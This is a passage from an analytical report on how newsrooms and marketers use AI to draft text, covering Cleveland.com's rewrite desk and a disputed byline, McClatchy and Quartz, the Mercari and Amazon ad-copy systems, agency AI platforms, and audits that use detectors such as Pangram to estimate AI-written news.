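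CJR's version is the one to rely on, because Quinn defended the practice to CJR by pointing out that the paper never disclosed its use of Microsoft Excel either. That defence would make no sense if every AI draft carried a label. The rule also explains what Oremus and Nover saw, since an AI draft under a reporter's sole name looks like any other story and an outsider notices only the labelled ones. Readers can therefore infer from the Express Desk label that AI wrote the draft, but AI may also have drafted stories without the label. Under this rule the story about the cruisers would carry only Drown's name.

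News organisations have tried other labels. Before the Express Desk, Cleveland.com credited some AI-drafted local stories to "Staff Reports" and added a note at the end, according to the alternative weekly Cleveland Scene. Fortune (2023) reported that BuzzFeed credited one travel article to a writer and "Buzzy the Robot".

In September 2026 the Cleveland system failed in a way its editors had not described. Cleveland.com published an Express Desk article about a county law director's resignation under the byline of government reporter Kaitlin Durbin while she was on her honeymoon. Durbin wrote on X that she had neither written nor reviewed it, and asked whether Cleveland.com thought it owned her name. The site removed her byline and added a correction (Dupré, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*, 2026). Quinn called it "a simple mistake" caused by a miscommunication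 between editors, and said the paper corrected it as soon as it learned of it from Durbin's post (quoted in Dynamics of Writing, *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline*, 2026).

The article's facts were not in dispute. But Quinn had written in February that reporters get the final say on every story, and the reporter named in the byline had no say in this one. Whoever reviewed the article either missed the byline or saw nothing wrong with it. Dynamics of Writing, a blog for journalism teachers, argues that this also damages the paper's other work, because readers who trusted a familiar byline now have to wonder whether that person wrote the story.

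The paper has been just as relaxed about labelling AI use outside its articles. Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute reported that in April it posted AI-generated videos on social media without labelling them, including one with animated versions of Quinn and a colleague.

### The critics' case

Four current and former *Plain Dealer* journalists told Oremus and Nover anonymously that the growing reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale. One said the AI-generated stories had few guardrails, despite the paper's claims about editing and fact-checking. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. Durbin's case is the only public evidence that this review does not always happen as Quinn describes.

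Another objection would apply even if every draft were accurate. The Lamp's essayist, a newsmagazine editor, argues that newspapers have young reporters write short items because it teaches them to judge news. While writing, a reporter discovers what to lead with, or which question they should have asked in the interview. A drafting tool neatly arranges whatever it receives, so the reporter may never notice what is missing. One reader commented under Kennedy's post that if the fifteenth paragraph won't work, the trouble is probably in the tenth, and if the writing won't work, it is probably in the reporting.

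This objection predates AI. The Baltimore newspaperman H. L. Mencken looked down on human rewrite men, and the essayist concedes that many good reporters write badly. But rewrite men practised writing every day, whereas in Cleveland one specialist supervises the drafts. Advance Local wanted someone who could already write, and its advertisement, *AI Rewrite Specialist*, called for at least five years of experience in journalism. Quinn has since suggested giving the role to new graduates so that they can learn what makes a good story. That would address the worry about training only if people can learn to judge stories by correcting drafts, which nobody has tested.

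Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, doubts that AI can handle the parts of local reporting that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a source is credible or why an event matters to a town. Quinn largely accepts this. He says that humans still do most of the writing on in-depth stories, and that the experiment is partly meant to find out when a story becomes too complex for the desk.

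The strongest disagreement is over the short news stories. Gina Chua, who runs a journalism and technology centre at the City University of New York, thinks AI can write them adequately, especially if a person checks the result. The *Plain Dealer*'s newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. A competent AI draft is better than no story about the cruisers, but if a young reporter would otherwise have written it, the paper gives up some training to save some time. Quinn's statement that the desk restored lost suburban coverage supports the view that these stories would otherwise go unwritten, at least in the three counties.

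Kennedy worries most about newsrooms with weaker safeguards. He cites the *Baltimore Sun*, which published two AI-generated analyses that staff had supposedly reviewed. One twice called Donald Trump the "former president". The *Sun*'s tool was writing analysis, while the Cleveland desk starts with a reporter's notes, which the checker can compare with the draft.

### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

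McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers, introduced a tool called the Content Scaling Agent in 2026. The tool mostly summarises articles written by staff reporters, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). This gives the company more items from the same reporting.

An AI summary of an edited article should be easier to check than a draft from notes, because every fact in the summary should appear in the article. But a summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The article about the Lorain County cruisers opens with the threat of repossession, and Moore says in the second paragraph that the leasing company had promised to leave the vehicles in service. A summary that kept the threat but left out the promise would alarm readers even though its facts were accurate. Publishing several versions of an article also creates extra work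 whenever the original needs a correction.

The reporter who wrote the original is the best person to catch a misleading summary. At the *Sacramento Bee*, however, the newsroom learned of the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of their own article. Reporters in McClatchy's unionised newsrooms then demanded that the company keep their names off the AI versions. Managers in many newsrooms agreed and put editors' names on the AI versions instead, with a note about the use of AI.

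The parts of editorial authority that Sorrentino and colleagues describe are now split among different people. The reporter knows the story, the company decided to produce a second version of it, and an editor who may never have spoken to the sources is responsible for that version. The editor can still catch a summary that contradicts the article, but an editor who didn't report the story will find it harder to notice when the summary misses the point.

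McClatchy had also tried using AI at the *Miami Herald*, which added a bot to its property coverage in 2021 and hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee AI-produced material. An employee told Mills Rodrigo that by July 2026 that person was simply reporting on property. McClatchy also bought Trend Hunter, which generates trend reports with AI, and articles by Trend Hunter staff about dubious health trends have since appeared across its newspapers' sites. Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* reports that the company laid off many of its journalists in September 2026 and that its executives have told staff its traditional local journalism is no longer a viable business.

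### High-volume publishing at Quartz

Quartz needs even less reporting for each article. Waugh (2026) found in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one writer published at least 52 articles on the site on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds for children to cybersecurity. Waugh puts the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day and describes most of it as rewrites from other sources. The site gives the writer a byline but no photograph, biography or email address.

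Neither Quartz nor the writer has confirmed how they produce the articles, but the volume leaves little doubt that AI is involved. Typing alone would take more than eight hours for 20,000 words at 40 words a minute. Waugh also cites an AI detector that rated one Quartz feature as entirely AI-written, but this is weaker evidence because detectors sometimes flag human writing.

The strategy makes some commercial sense. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025, when Quartz claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers. The newsletters still appear to carry original journalism. Websites earn less now because Google and social media send them fewer readers, so Quartz seems to be spending as little as possible on its site.

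In an early experiment, the technology site CNET posted 77 machine-generated stories, several of which needed corrections, as it admitted in 2023, according to Fortune. The Quartz writer would publish more than that in a day and a half.

A rewritten article repeats any errors in its source. The byline doesn't help readers much either, because it names someone they have no obvious way to contact about a mistake.

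### Does the time saved in drafting exceed the time spent checking?

On each story, a reporter saves the time it would take to write it, minus the time spent preparing notes for the desk and checking the draft. The newsroom's saving is that amount minus the specialist's time.

By a rough calculation from the Cleveland claims, if a reporter files four stories a day, or 20 a week, and gains one eight-hour day, the desk saves 24 minutes a story, after subtracting the time the reporter spends checking. A full-time specialist works 40 hours a week. The figures in the table hold only if every reporter who uses the desk gains the full day.

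| Reporters using the desk | Stories a week | Reporters' hours saved | Specialist's hours | Net hours for the newsroom | Specialist's minutes per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 40 | −16 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 160 | 64 | 40 | +24 | 15 |

With three reporters the newsroom loses time, and with five it breaks even. It saves time only if the specialist spends less than the 24 minutes the reporter saves on each story, including reading the notes, instructing the tool, comparing the draft with the notes and editing it. As more reporters use the desk, it saves more time, but the specialist has less time to check each story. Neither CJR nor Oremus and Nover say how many reporters use it.

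The table overstates the desk's loss, because an editor would also have to edit human drafts. If that takes ten minutes a story, three reporters' work would need ten hours of editing a week anyway, and the loss falls from 16 hours to six.

Comparing salaries leads to a similar conclusion. Advance Local offered the specialist $65,000 to $70,000 a year. If a reporter costs about the same, Quinn could have hired one instead and gained five working days a week, though the new reporter would have spent some of them writing. The desk is clearly the better use of the money only if it frees a day a week for more than five reporters.

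McClatchy's summaries need much less checking. If the tool cuts an 800-word article to 200 words, an editor reading at 240 words a minute can read both versions in just over four minutes. Writing the short version by hand would probably take longer. The time saving disappears if the editor has to ask the reporter whether the summary is fair.

Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day would leave Quartz about nine minutes for each. Reading all 20,000 words would take 83 minutes, and reading sources of the same length would take another 83. That would leave about six minutes an article for choosing the subject, running the tool, editing and publishing. A five-minute phone call per article to confirm one fact would take more than four hours of the day.

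## How do agencies, companies and clients use AI to produce marketing copy?

Some marketing departments publish far more AI-written text than Cleveland.com or Quartz, and people read only a sample of it before publication. The risk is limited because a weak advertisement costs little and the departments can soon tell from customers' clicks which wording works. The big advertising groups sell their clients access to similar systems and make claims about speed that outsiders struggle to check. Other companies have replaced their writers with a chatbot, and some of those writers now correct AI drafts for less money.

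### One email campaign, from brief to live test

Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace where people sell goods to each other, emails lapsed users a list of items they might like. The standard subject line uses a template that names the first item and adds that it and others are on sale. Jobson, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles*, describe how Mercari, their employer, tried writing the subject lines with a language model instead.

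The brief was to win back people who had bought something in the past six months but hadn't opened the app for a week. The team put the brand rules into a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each request. The rules covered length, content, tone, banned wording and calls to action. The prompt also included good and bad subject lines from Mercari's past emails. Native speakers checked the phrasing, because a small change in formality can alter the tone of a Japanese sentence a lot.

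Mercari tried a small model that it could run itself, but the titles the model wrote were bland. One began "Boost Your Productivity" and then listed a water bottle and an office chair. The team chose OpenAI's GPT-4o mini instead, at an estimated cost of $300 a week.

Project managers, engineers and brand executives then reviewed three rounds of output, using a sample of 1,000 titles. They found repetitive phrasing, odd combinations of items, words cut off in the middle and unnatural Japanese. The engineers rewrote the prompt and added a filter that drops any item whose name contains a word on a list of sensitive terms. The list includes "30kg", because a 30-kilogram bag of rice might put off older customers. Screening for *baka*, slang for "stupid", also caught a title about "silver carts", wheeled walkers for older people, because their Japanese name contains similar sounds.

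Seven reviews followed, covering trust and safety, marketing, branding, law, security, intellectual property and AI ethics. The lawyers examined the prompt and some sample titles, and judged inappropriate output unlikely. After the intellectual property review, Mercari added a note to the end of every email saying AI had written the title.

All these people approved the system rather than the individual titles. The model wrote a title for each of more than half a million recipients, so nobody could have read them all before they went out. In Cleveland, by contrast, a specialist and a reporter are supposed to read every draft.

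In the live test, Mercari randomly assigned over a million users to the template or the AI titles. People who got the AI titles tapped on items in the email 24% more often, but Mercari detected no rise in purchases. Slightly fewer people in the AI group received an email (0.9% fewer), possibly because Jobson and colleagues had limited how often the system could retry a failed title.

### Choosing among variants at Amazon

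Mercari's system wrote one title per person, but many companies generate several versions of an advertisement and choose among them. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Amazon built for the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

Given a search such as "wireless headphones for gym", the system looks up matching products and writes about 12 headlines and 3 descriptions. Headlines have to stay under 30 characters, and the model kept exceeding the limit, so it now writes twice as many as needed and a further request shortens them. An earlier model, given the search "Stanley Cup", wrote about ice hockey for shoppers who wanted a fashionable water bottle. The product lookup is meant to prevent such mistakes.

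A program then removes advertisements with banned terms or formatting faults, and another language model scores the rest for relevance and for whether they are too narrow. Amazon had human reviewers judge 150,000 advertisements for 10,000 search terms, and they accepted 97%. The table shows the main reasons they rejected the others, with the numbers calculated from the percentages.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Approximate number of ads |
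|---|---|---|
| Not relevant to the search | 49% | 2,040 |
| Too specific | 22% | 940 |
| Claims too much | 14% | 580 |
| Mentions a sale | 7% | 300 |
| Narrows the audience, e.g. "for kids" | 6% | 250 |

The reviewers were less reliable than the 97% suggests. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of their decisions and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. If those rates hold for all 150,000 advertisements, the reviewers correctly rejected about 3,000 and accepted about 4,400 that they should have rejected, so they caught only about 40% of the bad ones. Liu and colleagues consider the overall error rate of under 4% a sign that the review can be trusted, but most of the advertisements were fine, so a reviewer could achieve a low error rate by accepting nearly everything.

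The same problem affects the AI judge, which Amazon developed to save the cost of human review. It agreed with the human reviewers about 90% of the time, but if the test advertisements had as small a share of rejections as the original 150,000, a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often.

### Why marketers can tolerate more mistakes than editors

Marketers may gain from hundreds of versions of a message because customers respond to different wording, whereas a newspaper usually needs one accurate version of a story. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review of research on automated messages, finds that a language model adds the most value when there are several plausible ways to present the offer, customers are sensitive to wording, and the company knows enough about them to personalise the message. Reminders about abandoned shopping carts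 usually meet these conditions, but templates remain better for password resets and fraud warnings, which don't.

Extra versions are also cheap. A person taking one minute for each of Mercari's half a million subject lines would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. OpenAI charged a few hundred dollars to generate them. No employer would have paid a writer to do this. At both Mercari and Amazon, the model replaced a template and produced text that nobody would otherwise have written, rather than taking over a copywriter's existing work.

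Marketers can measure results quickly and cheaply by counting clicks. Newsrooms count page views too, but can't use them to check whether a quotation is genuine. Clicks are still an imperfect guide. At Mercari, for example, more taps brought no detectable increase in sales. A company that chooses copy by clicks alone may also favour wording that promises too much.

Mistakes are also less serious in advertising than in news. An irrelevant advertisement, the most common fault at Amazon, wastes the price of a click or loses a sale. The company can withdraw it without telling anyone, whereas a newspaper is expected to publish a correction. Exaggerated claims are worse because they can lead to complaints or legal trouble, but only about one in 260 of Amazon's advertisements contained them. Banks and drug companies should tolerate far fewer errors, because a false claim about their products can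 do real harm.

### The advertising groups' own platforms

WPP, Publicis and Omnicom each own many advertising agencies, and each has built an AI platform for its staff and clients. Besides writing, the platforms cover market research, images and buying advertising space, among other things.

In October 2025 the British group WPP launched Open Pro, a version of its WPP Open platform that lets clients plan a campaign, generate the advertisements and publish them without agency staff. WPP is aiming it at online sellers who test large numbers of advertisements and at small businesses that could not afford an agency before (WPP, 2025). WPP is also working with the software company Adobe on tools that keep content consistent with a client's brand (Adobe, 2026).

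Publicis, based in Paris, built its platform, Marcel, with Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that they would build another system combining AI agents with customer data. The group's production arm, Publicis Production, says it has more than 30 specialised agents working alongside 6,000 people. Publicis has also bought AdgeAI, a start-up whose software tries to predict which advertisements will do well. According to Marketing Dive, it bought the company to help clients who are struggling to maintain quality as the volume of content grows.

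Omnicom introduced a new version of its Omni platform in January 2026, promising "measurable sales growth" (Omnicom, 2026). It is also developing a system with Adobe for retailers, carmakers, and financial and drug companies, with email as one of five main uses. Omnicom's *Human & AI Collaboration* describes a division of labour similar to the one at Mercari, in which AI handles compliance checks and passes work between teams while people make the judgement calls.

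The groups' figures on their own success are hard to interpret. In WPP's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*, chief executive Cindy Rose writes that close to 90% of client-facing staff use WPP Open every day. The platform does so many things that this figure is weak evidence about copywriting, and it might include an employee who opens the platform once to look up a document.

Omnicom's best-known claim is a speed gain of 25% to 55%. Its own site gives this range for the work of creative teams, but Campaign India's *Omnicom introduces next-gen Omni at CES* gives it for production, so it is unclear what the company timed. The range is closer to the gains researchers have found in controlled experiments than to those in real workplaces.

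Few outsiders have evaluated agencies' AI platforms, and their findings are mostly unflattering. Digiday's *Agency AI pitches are starting to face harder questions* reports the conclusions of the consultancy 3C Ventures, which examined many of these platforms in 2026. 3C found that agencies described their platforms in almost identical terms, although the underlying technology differed greatly. It also found no widely accepted way to separate the AI's contribution from that of the agency's staff. If a campaign sells more shoes, for example, the increase can't simply be credited to the AI, because strategists and media buyers worked on the campaign too.

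Jay Wilson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in Digiday's *Agencies punt budget growth expectations to 2027* (2026) that marketing chiefs renewing their agency contracts still weren't seeing lower fees. But agencies aren't charging much for the technology. Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026), based on research with the agencies' trade association 4As, found that 61% of agencies treat AI as a cost of doing business. Fewer than 10% make money from generative AI as a line of business, according to Forrester's *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity*.

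If clients aren't paying less and agencies rarely charge for AI, either the time saved is going into profits or extra work, or the savings are smaller than agencies claim. Higher profits seem an unlikely explanation at WPP, where the operating margin before exceptional items fell from 15% to 13% in 2025. WPP's *Strategy Update and 2025 Preliminary Results* (2026) shows that revenue, excluding costs passed on to clients, fell by 5.4% like-for-like. The decline narrowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026).

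These results show that near-universal use of an AI platform has not so far been enough to make an agency group grow. They aren't a fair test of the platform, though, because WPP lost clients for several reasons and blames its complicated structure, and it might have done worse without AI.

### Clients with a chatbot, and writers who edit its drafts

Clients can replace writers with AI without using a platform. A shop owner, for example, can paste a specification into ChatGPT and ask for a product description. Few companies announce that they have replaced writers this way, so much of the evidence comes from the writers they dropped.

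In early 2023, a manager whom the BBC called Benjamin Miller led a team of more than 60 writers and editors who produced promotional articles for a technology company. To cut costs, the company first used AI to produce outlines for the writers to follow. It then had ChatGPT write the whole articles and fired most of the team. Those who stayed edited the text to make it sound more human, and by 2024 Miller was doing this alone. The BBC withheld his real name and the company's because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

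In 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant published similar accounts from 12 copywriters in his series *AI Killed My Job*. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, quotes one who had hoped to employ other people but ended up editing AI drafts "at a steep discount", because clients thought most of the work was already done. Merchant's series is about people who lost work to AI, so it can't show how common their experience is. But ProCopywriters found that 35% of British copywriters are obliged to use AI, which suggests that at least the pressure to use it is widespread.

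Whether the discount is fair depends on how much work remains. Suppose a product page takes a copywriter four hours, two of them spent drafting. If the client supplies an AI draft that takes an hour to correct, the job still takes three hours, and a fair discount would be 25%. If the draft has to be rewritten completely, there should be no discount. A client who sees a fluent page may find this hard to believe, because the research and checking don't show.

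The work also differs from that of Cleveland's rewrite specialist, who is salaried and can check the draft against a reporter's notes. Miller's team mainly had to disguise the machine's style. An editor without notes or access to the client's experts can improve the sentences but is unlikely to spot a false claim about the product.

Clients who write their own copy also lose an outside writer who might object. In the ProCopywriters survey, 13% of respondents said someone had asked them to write misleading or unethical copy in the past year, and only 23% of them wrote it. A chatbot might refuse too, but a client can easily reword the request.

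### How much commercial text is AI-written?

The best estimates of AI use come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 537,413 corporate press releases and 304 million job postings, mostly from LinkedIn.

Their method estimates AI use across a whole collection of texts, whereas an AI detector judges each text separately. They took documents written before ChatGPT and had a language model reduce them to bullet points, then expand the points into full text again. They compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewritten versions to find which words the model overuses. For each later month, they calculated the mixture of human and AI sentences that best explained the words in a sample of up to 2,000 documents. The resulting figure, such as 24% for press releases, is the share of sentences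 that AI wrote or substantially changed, not the share of documents it wrote.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text whose true AI share they knew. Its estimates were slightly too high every time, by two to three percentage points for press releases. The last column of the table shows the estimates minus the error they found at about the same AI share.

| Text | Latest data | Estimated AI share | Adjusted for the error |
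|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | Sept 2024 | 24% | about 21% |
| Press releases on PR Newswire | Sept 2024 | 16.5% | about 13% |
| All job postings | Oct 2023 | 3–4% | about 2–3% |
| Job postings by small firms founded after 2015 | Oct 2023 | 14% | about 13% |

Among small firms, defined here as those that post no more than two jobs a year, AI wrote about 4% of the job advertisement text at firms founded before 1980, before any adjustment. This fits the idea that young, small companies are quickest to use a chatbot for their own writing. It doesn't show that they would otherwise have hired a writer, since many founders would have written the advertisement themselves.

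The method also misses AI text that a person has edited heavily, and it may not recognise text from newer models. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest treating their figures as a lower bound. For the same reason, the levelling-off they found from late 2023 may not mean that companies stopped adopting AI. Surveys of copywriters show that use kept rising after that.

The estimates are now old, and press releases and job postings aren't copywriting in the usual sense. British copywriters' 2026 estimate is the closest newer figure, but it isn't comparable with Liang's because it counts finished pieces rather than sentences. Averages also don't show how quickly a single company can change. Mercari, for example, switched half of its test emails to AI titles in a week.

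Some of this text ends up in the news. When Cleveland.com's rewrite desk works from a press release, AI may already have written part of the release.

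## How much published news is written by AI, and how accurate is it?

AI text reaches news pages through newsrooms' own tools and through material from outside, such as press releases. In the largest audit of newspapers, a detector found AI text in about one in eleven articles on American newspaper sites in the summer of 2025, and hardly any of those articles carried a notice disclosing it. In a check of 200 articles, 41% of those the detector attributed to AI contained false claims, compared with 5% of those it attributed to people.

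Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) report these results in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, using a detector called Pangram. Two of the researchers, Max Spero and Bradley Emi, founded the company that sells Pangram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, so independent tests of it matter a great deal.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

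A detector can miss AI texts as well as wrongly flag human ones. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) compares these errors to those in Covid testing, which taught the public to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

Some detectors, such as GPTZero, measure how predictable the wording is and how much that predictability varies, because language models tend to choose likely words. Pangram is a neural network trained to tell human from AI text. According to the research group Epoch AI, its makers keep retraining it on the kinds of human writing it is worst at recognising. Pangram cuts an article into segments, scores each one for signs of AI, and labels the whole article as human-written, mixed or AI-generated.

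AI detectors need a cutoff score above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher cutoff means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on passages that people wrote before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages. The table shows the results for news.

| Detector | Human news articles flagged | AI news articles missed |
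|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3%, depending on the model |
| OriginalityAI | 0.26% | 0–1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 78% | 6–14% |

The choice of detector matters, since an audit using the open-source program would have labeled nearly everything AI-written. But the table overstates the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff for each one that worked best on these same passages. Their sample of 300 human news articles is also too small to measure a rate as low as 0.08%.

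### The audit of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspaper websites between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They started with a list of 6,175 sites, kept those with a working feed of new articles, and downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each about twice a week. The AI-text detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 17,059 articles (9.1%).

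A mixed label means some segments look human and others look like AI. It doesn't show whether a reporter used a chatbot to smooth two paragraphs or to write half the draft. An "AI-generated" label also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the text.

Only 1,453 of the 34,608 authors, about 4%, had any flagged article, and more than half of those mostly published mixed ones. This fits the surveys, in which journalists used AI far more often for transcribing and research than for drafting. A few writers relied heavily on AI. Russell and colleagues followed ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles. The most prolific published 576 articles in 2025, of which 519 were flagged.

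AI text also appears in articles that people wrote. Russell and colleagues used Pangram to check the long quotations in some 30,000 articles separately from the rest of the text, and found 1,376 articles with at least one quotation that looked AI-written. In 973 of them, the rest of the article looked human-written. One was a report in California's *Calexico Chronicle* about a grant for shade and greenery at schools. Somebody had probably sent the quotation to the reporter.

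In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, an article for Pangram's makers, Aerts (2026) found AI text in 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026, about double the share a year earlier. A newspaper that bans AI from its own newsroom will still print some AI text from press releases.

### Which papers, topics and languages

The share of flagged articles varies enormously.

| Group of articles | Flagged as mixed or AI-generated |
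|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

The typical small newspaper resembles the typical large one in its use of AI, but a minority of small papers that use AI heavily pull up the average for small papers. Russell and colleagues calculated the AI share for each paper. Among 750 papers with circulations below 100,000, the average share was 8.5% and the median was 2.9%. The median for the 24 larger papers was 1.8%. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019, cover print only, and exist for about half of the papers.

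Ownership is part of the explanation. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, compared with under 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the *Washington Post*. Boone's papers used AI across many subjects, and 68% of their science and technology articles were flagged. Advance Publications, the parent of Cleveland.com, used AI mainly for weather reports, 81% of which were flagged, and it discloses this use. Some of these topic percentages may be based on as few as five articles, the minimum Russell and colleagues required for each topic and owner. They collected their data before Cleveland.com opened its rewrite desk and McClatchy introduced its summarising tool.

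Weather is the most automated topic, but it adds little to the total because it accounts for less than 1% of articles. Weather, science and health together make up only about 9% of the flagged articles.

Most of the flagged articles in other languages are in Spanish, but AI translation is an unlikely cause of the 31%. Russell and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the results through Pangram. Of the 100 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written in English, it flagged only four in Spanish. More often, Pangram missed AI text in translation that it had caught in the original. Other translation tools may leave different traces.

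### Could the detector be wrong about 17,059 articles?

Russell and colleagues measured Pangram's false-positive rate themselves on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, so almost none could have been written with ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of them (0.1%). At that rate, if people had written all 186,507 articles, it would have wrongly flagged about 187, but it flagged 17,059.

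Other estimates of the false positive rate are both lower and higher. Pangram's own *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts it at 0.001% for news. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial detector, on almost half a million web pages. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the .com pages collected in 2021 and 2022, presumably nearly all by mistake.

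| Assumed false-positive rate | Source of the rate | Human articles wrongly flagged | Share of the 17,059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | The company's tests on news | 2 | 0.01% |
| 0.08% | Independent test on news | 149 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | Opinion pieces from before ChatGPT | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1% | Web pages from before ChatGPT | 1,865 | 11% |

Even in the worst case, about 15,200 articles remain, or 8% of the total. The overall result doesn't depend on trusting the company.

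False positives matter more when few articles are flagged. In the news sections of the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 0.7% of articles, about 72 out of 10,129. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about ten of those flags, or one in seven, would be mistakes. A flag on a single article is even weaker evidence, and Russell and colleagues explicitly decline to accuse any reporter or paper.

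The mixed label may be unreliable too. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applicants, Pangram had a much higher false-positive rate when mixed verdicts counted as AI use. On old opinion pieces, the rate was only 0.1% even with mixed verdicts counted. But those pieces had been edited at three national papers, whereas much of the audit consists of club notices, match reports and council news from small papers.

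Pangram flagged almost none of the articles the ten reporters wrote before ChatGPT, about 16% of those from 2023 and 40% of those from 2025. This suggests it isn't simply mistaking their style for a machine's, because it would then have flagged the older articles too.

Russell and colleagues also gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. If Pangram was wrong about all of the other 108, the AI-generated share would fall from 5.2% to 4.1%. Russell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the two programs treat mixed text.

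### What detectors miss

Undetected AI text is the larger problem, and it has probably grown since the audit. Epoch AI tested Pangram on 495 passages by well-known authors and 594 by language models. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 AI passages that came from a simple request. When Epoch AI showed the models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style, Pangram missed 30 of the 297 resulting passages. It missed a quarter of the imitated scientific writing but only 4% of the imitated blog posts, which are closer to journalism.

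Text from new models is harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language model versions rewrite the abstracts of old scientific papers. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 80% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

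To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors. A detector trained only on text from OpenAI's earlier models caught 27% of GPT-5's rewrites, while detectors trained on a model's own output caught nearly all of that model's rewrites. Detectors failed when a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors. A detector's accuracy can therefore drop sharply when a new model comes out, then recover once its maker retrains it.

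Abstracts are short and formal, so Pangram's miss rate is probably lower for news. Still, it misses AI text far more often than it wrongly flags human text. If it missed a fifth of AI articles in summer 2025, their true share was about 11%.

The 9% figure is also more than a year old. Russell and colleagues have since added articles up to 12 June 2026 to their dashboard, AI News Audit (2025), and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram, which keeps the old and new articles comparable. Their announcement of the update did not include a new overall figure.

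### Other counts

An earlier audit, *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found the same difference between local and national outlets with other detectors. It covered more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, including opinion pieces from major, local and college newspapers, and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated articles rose about tenfold in local opinion pages and nearly ninefold in college papers, but much less at major outlets.

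The size of the tenfold rise depends on the starting point, and almost everything that a detector flags in articles from before ChatGPT is either a mistake or text from an older kind of automation. Ansari and colleagues found weather forecasts and subscription notices among their flagged articles, and template text may have raised the weather figures in the newspaper audit too. But Ansari and colleagues probably also missed a lot of AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno tested two of the three detectors used in that study, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on scientific abstracts, and both missed more than two-thirds of the AI rewrites.

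Ansari and colleagues also found that the first 40% of an opinion piece was the most likely to be AI-written and the last 20% the least. They suggest that writers use AI to get started and then finish the piece themselves.

*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised 2.5% of articles in three Turkish newspapers between 2023 and January 2026. The estimate came from 300 articles a year and showed no clear trend, although use of AI almost certainly grew over that period. A detector with a constant false-positive rate would also produce a flat 2.5%, so the estimate is weak evidence that the newspapers used AI at all.

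Newspapers still contain much less AI text than the web as a whole. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and lists from the web and found that about half of new ones have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of the web pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. The gap is wide, although both counts run into 2026, when newspapers may have been using more AI than they were during the audit.

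### The opinion pages

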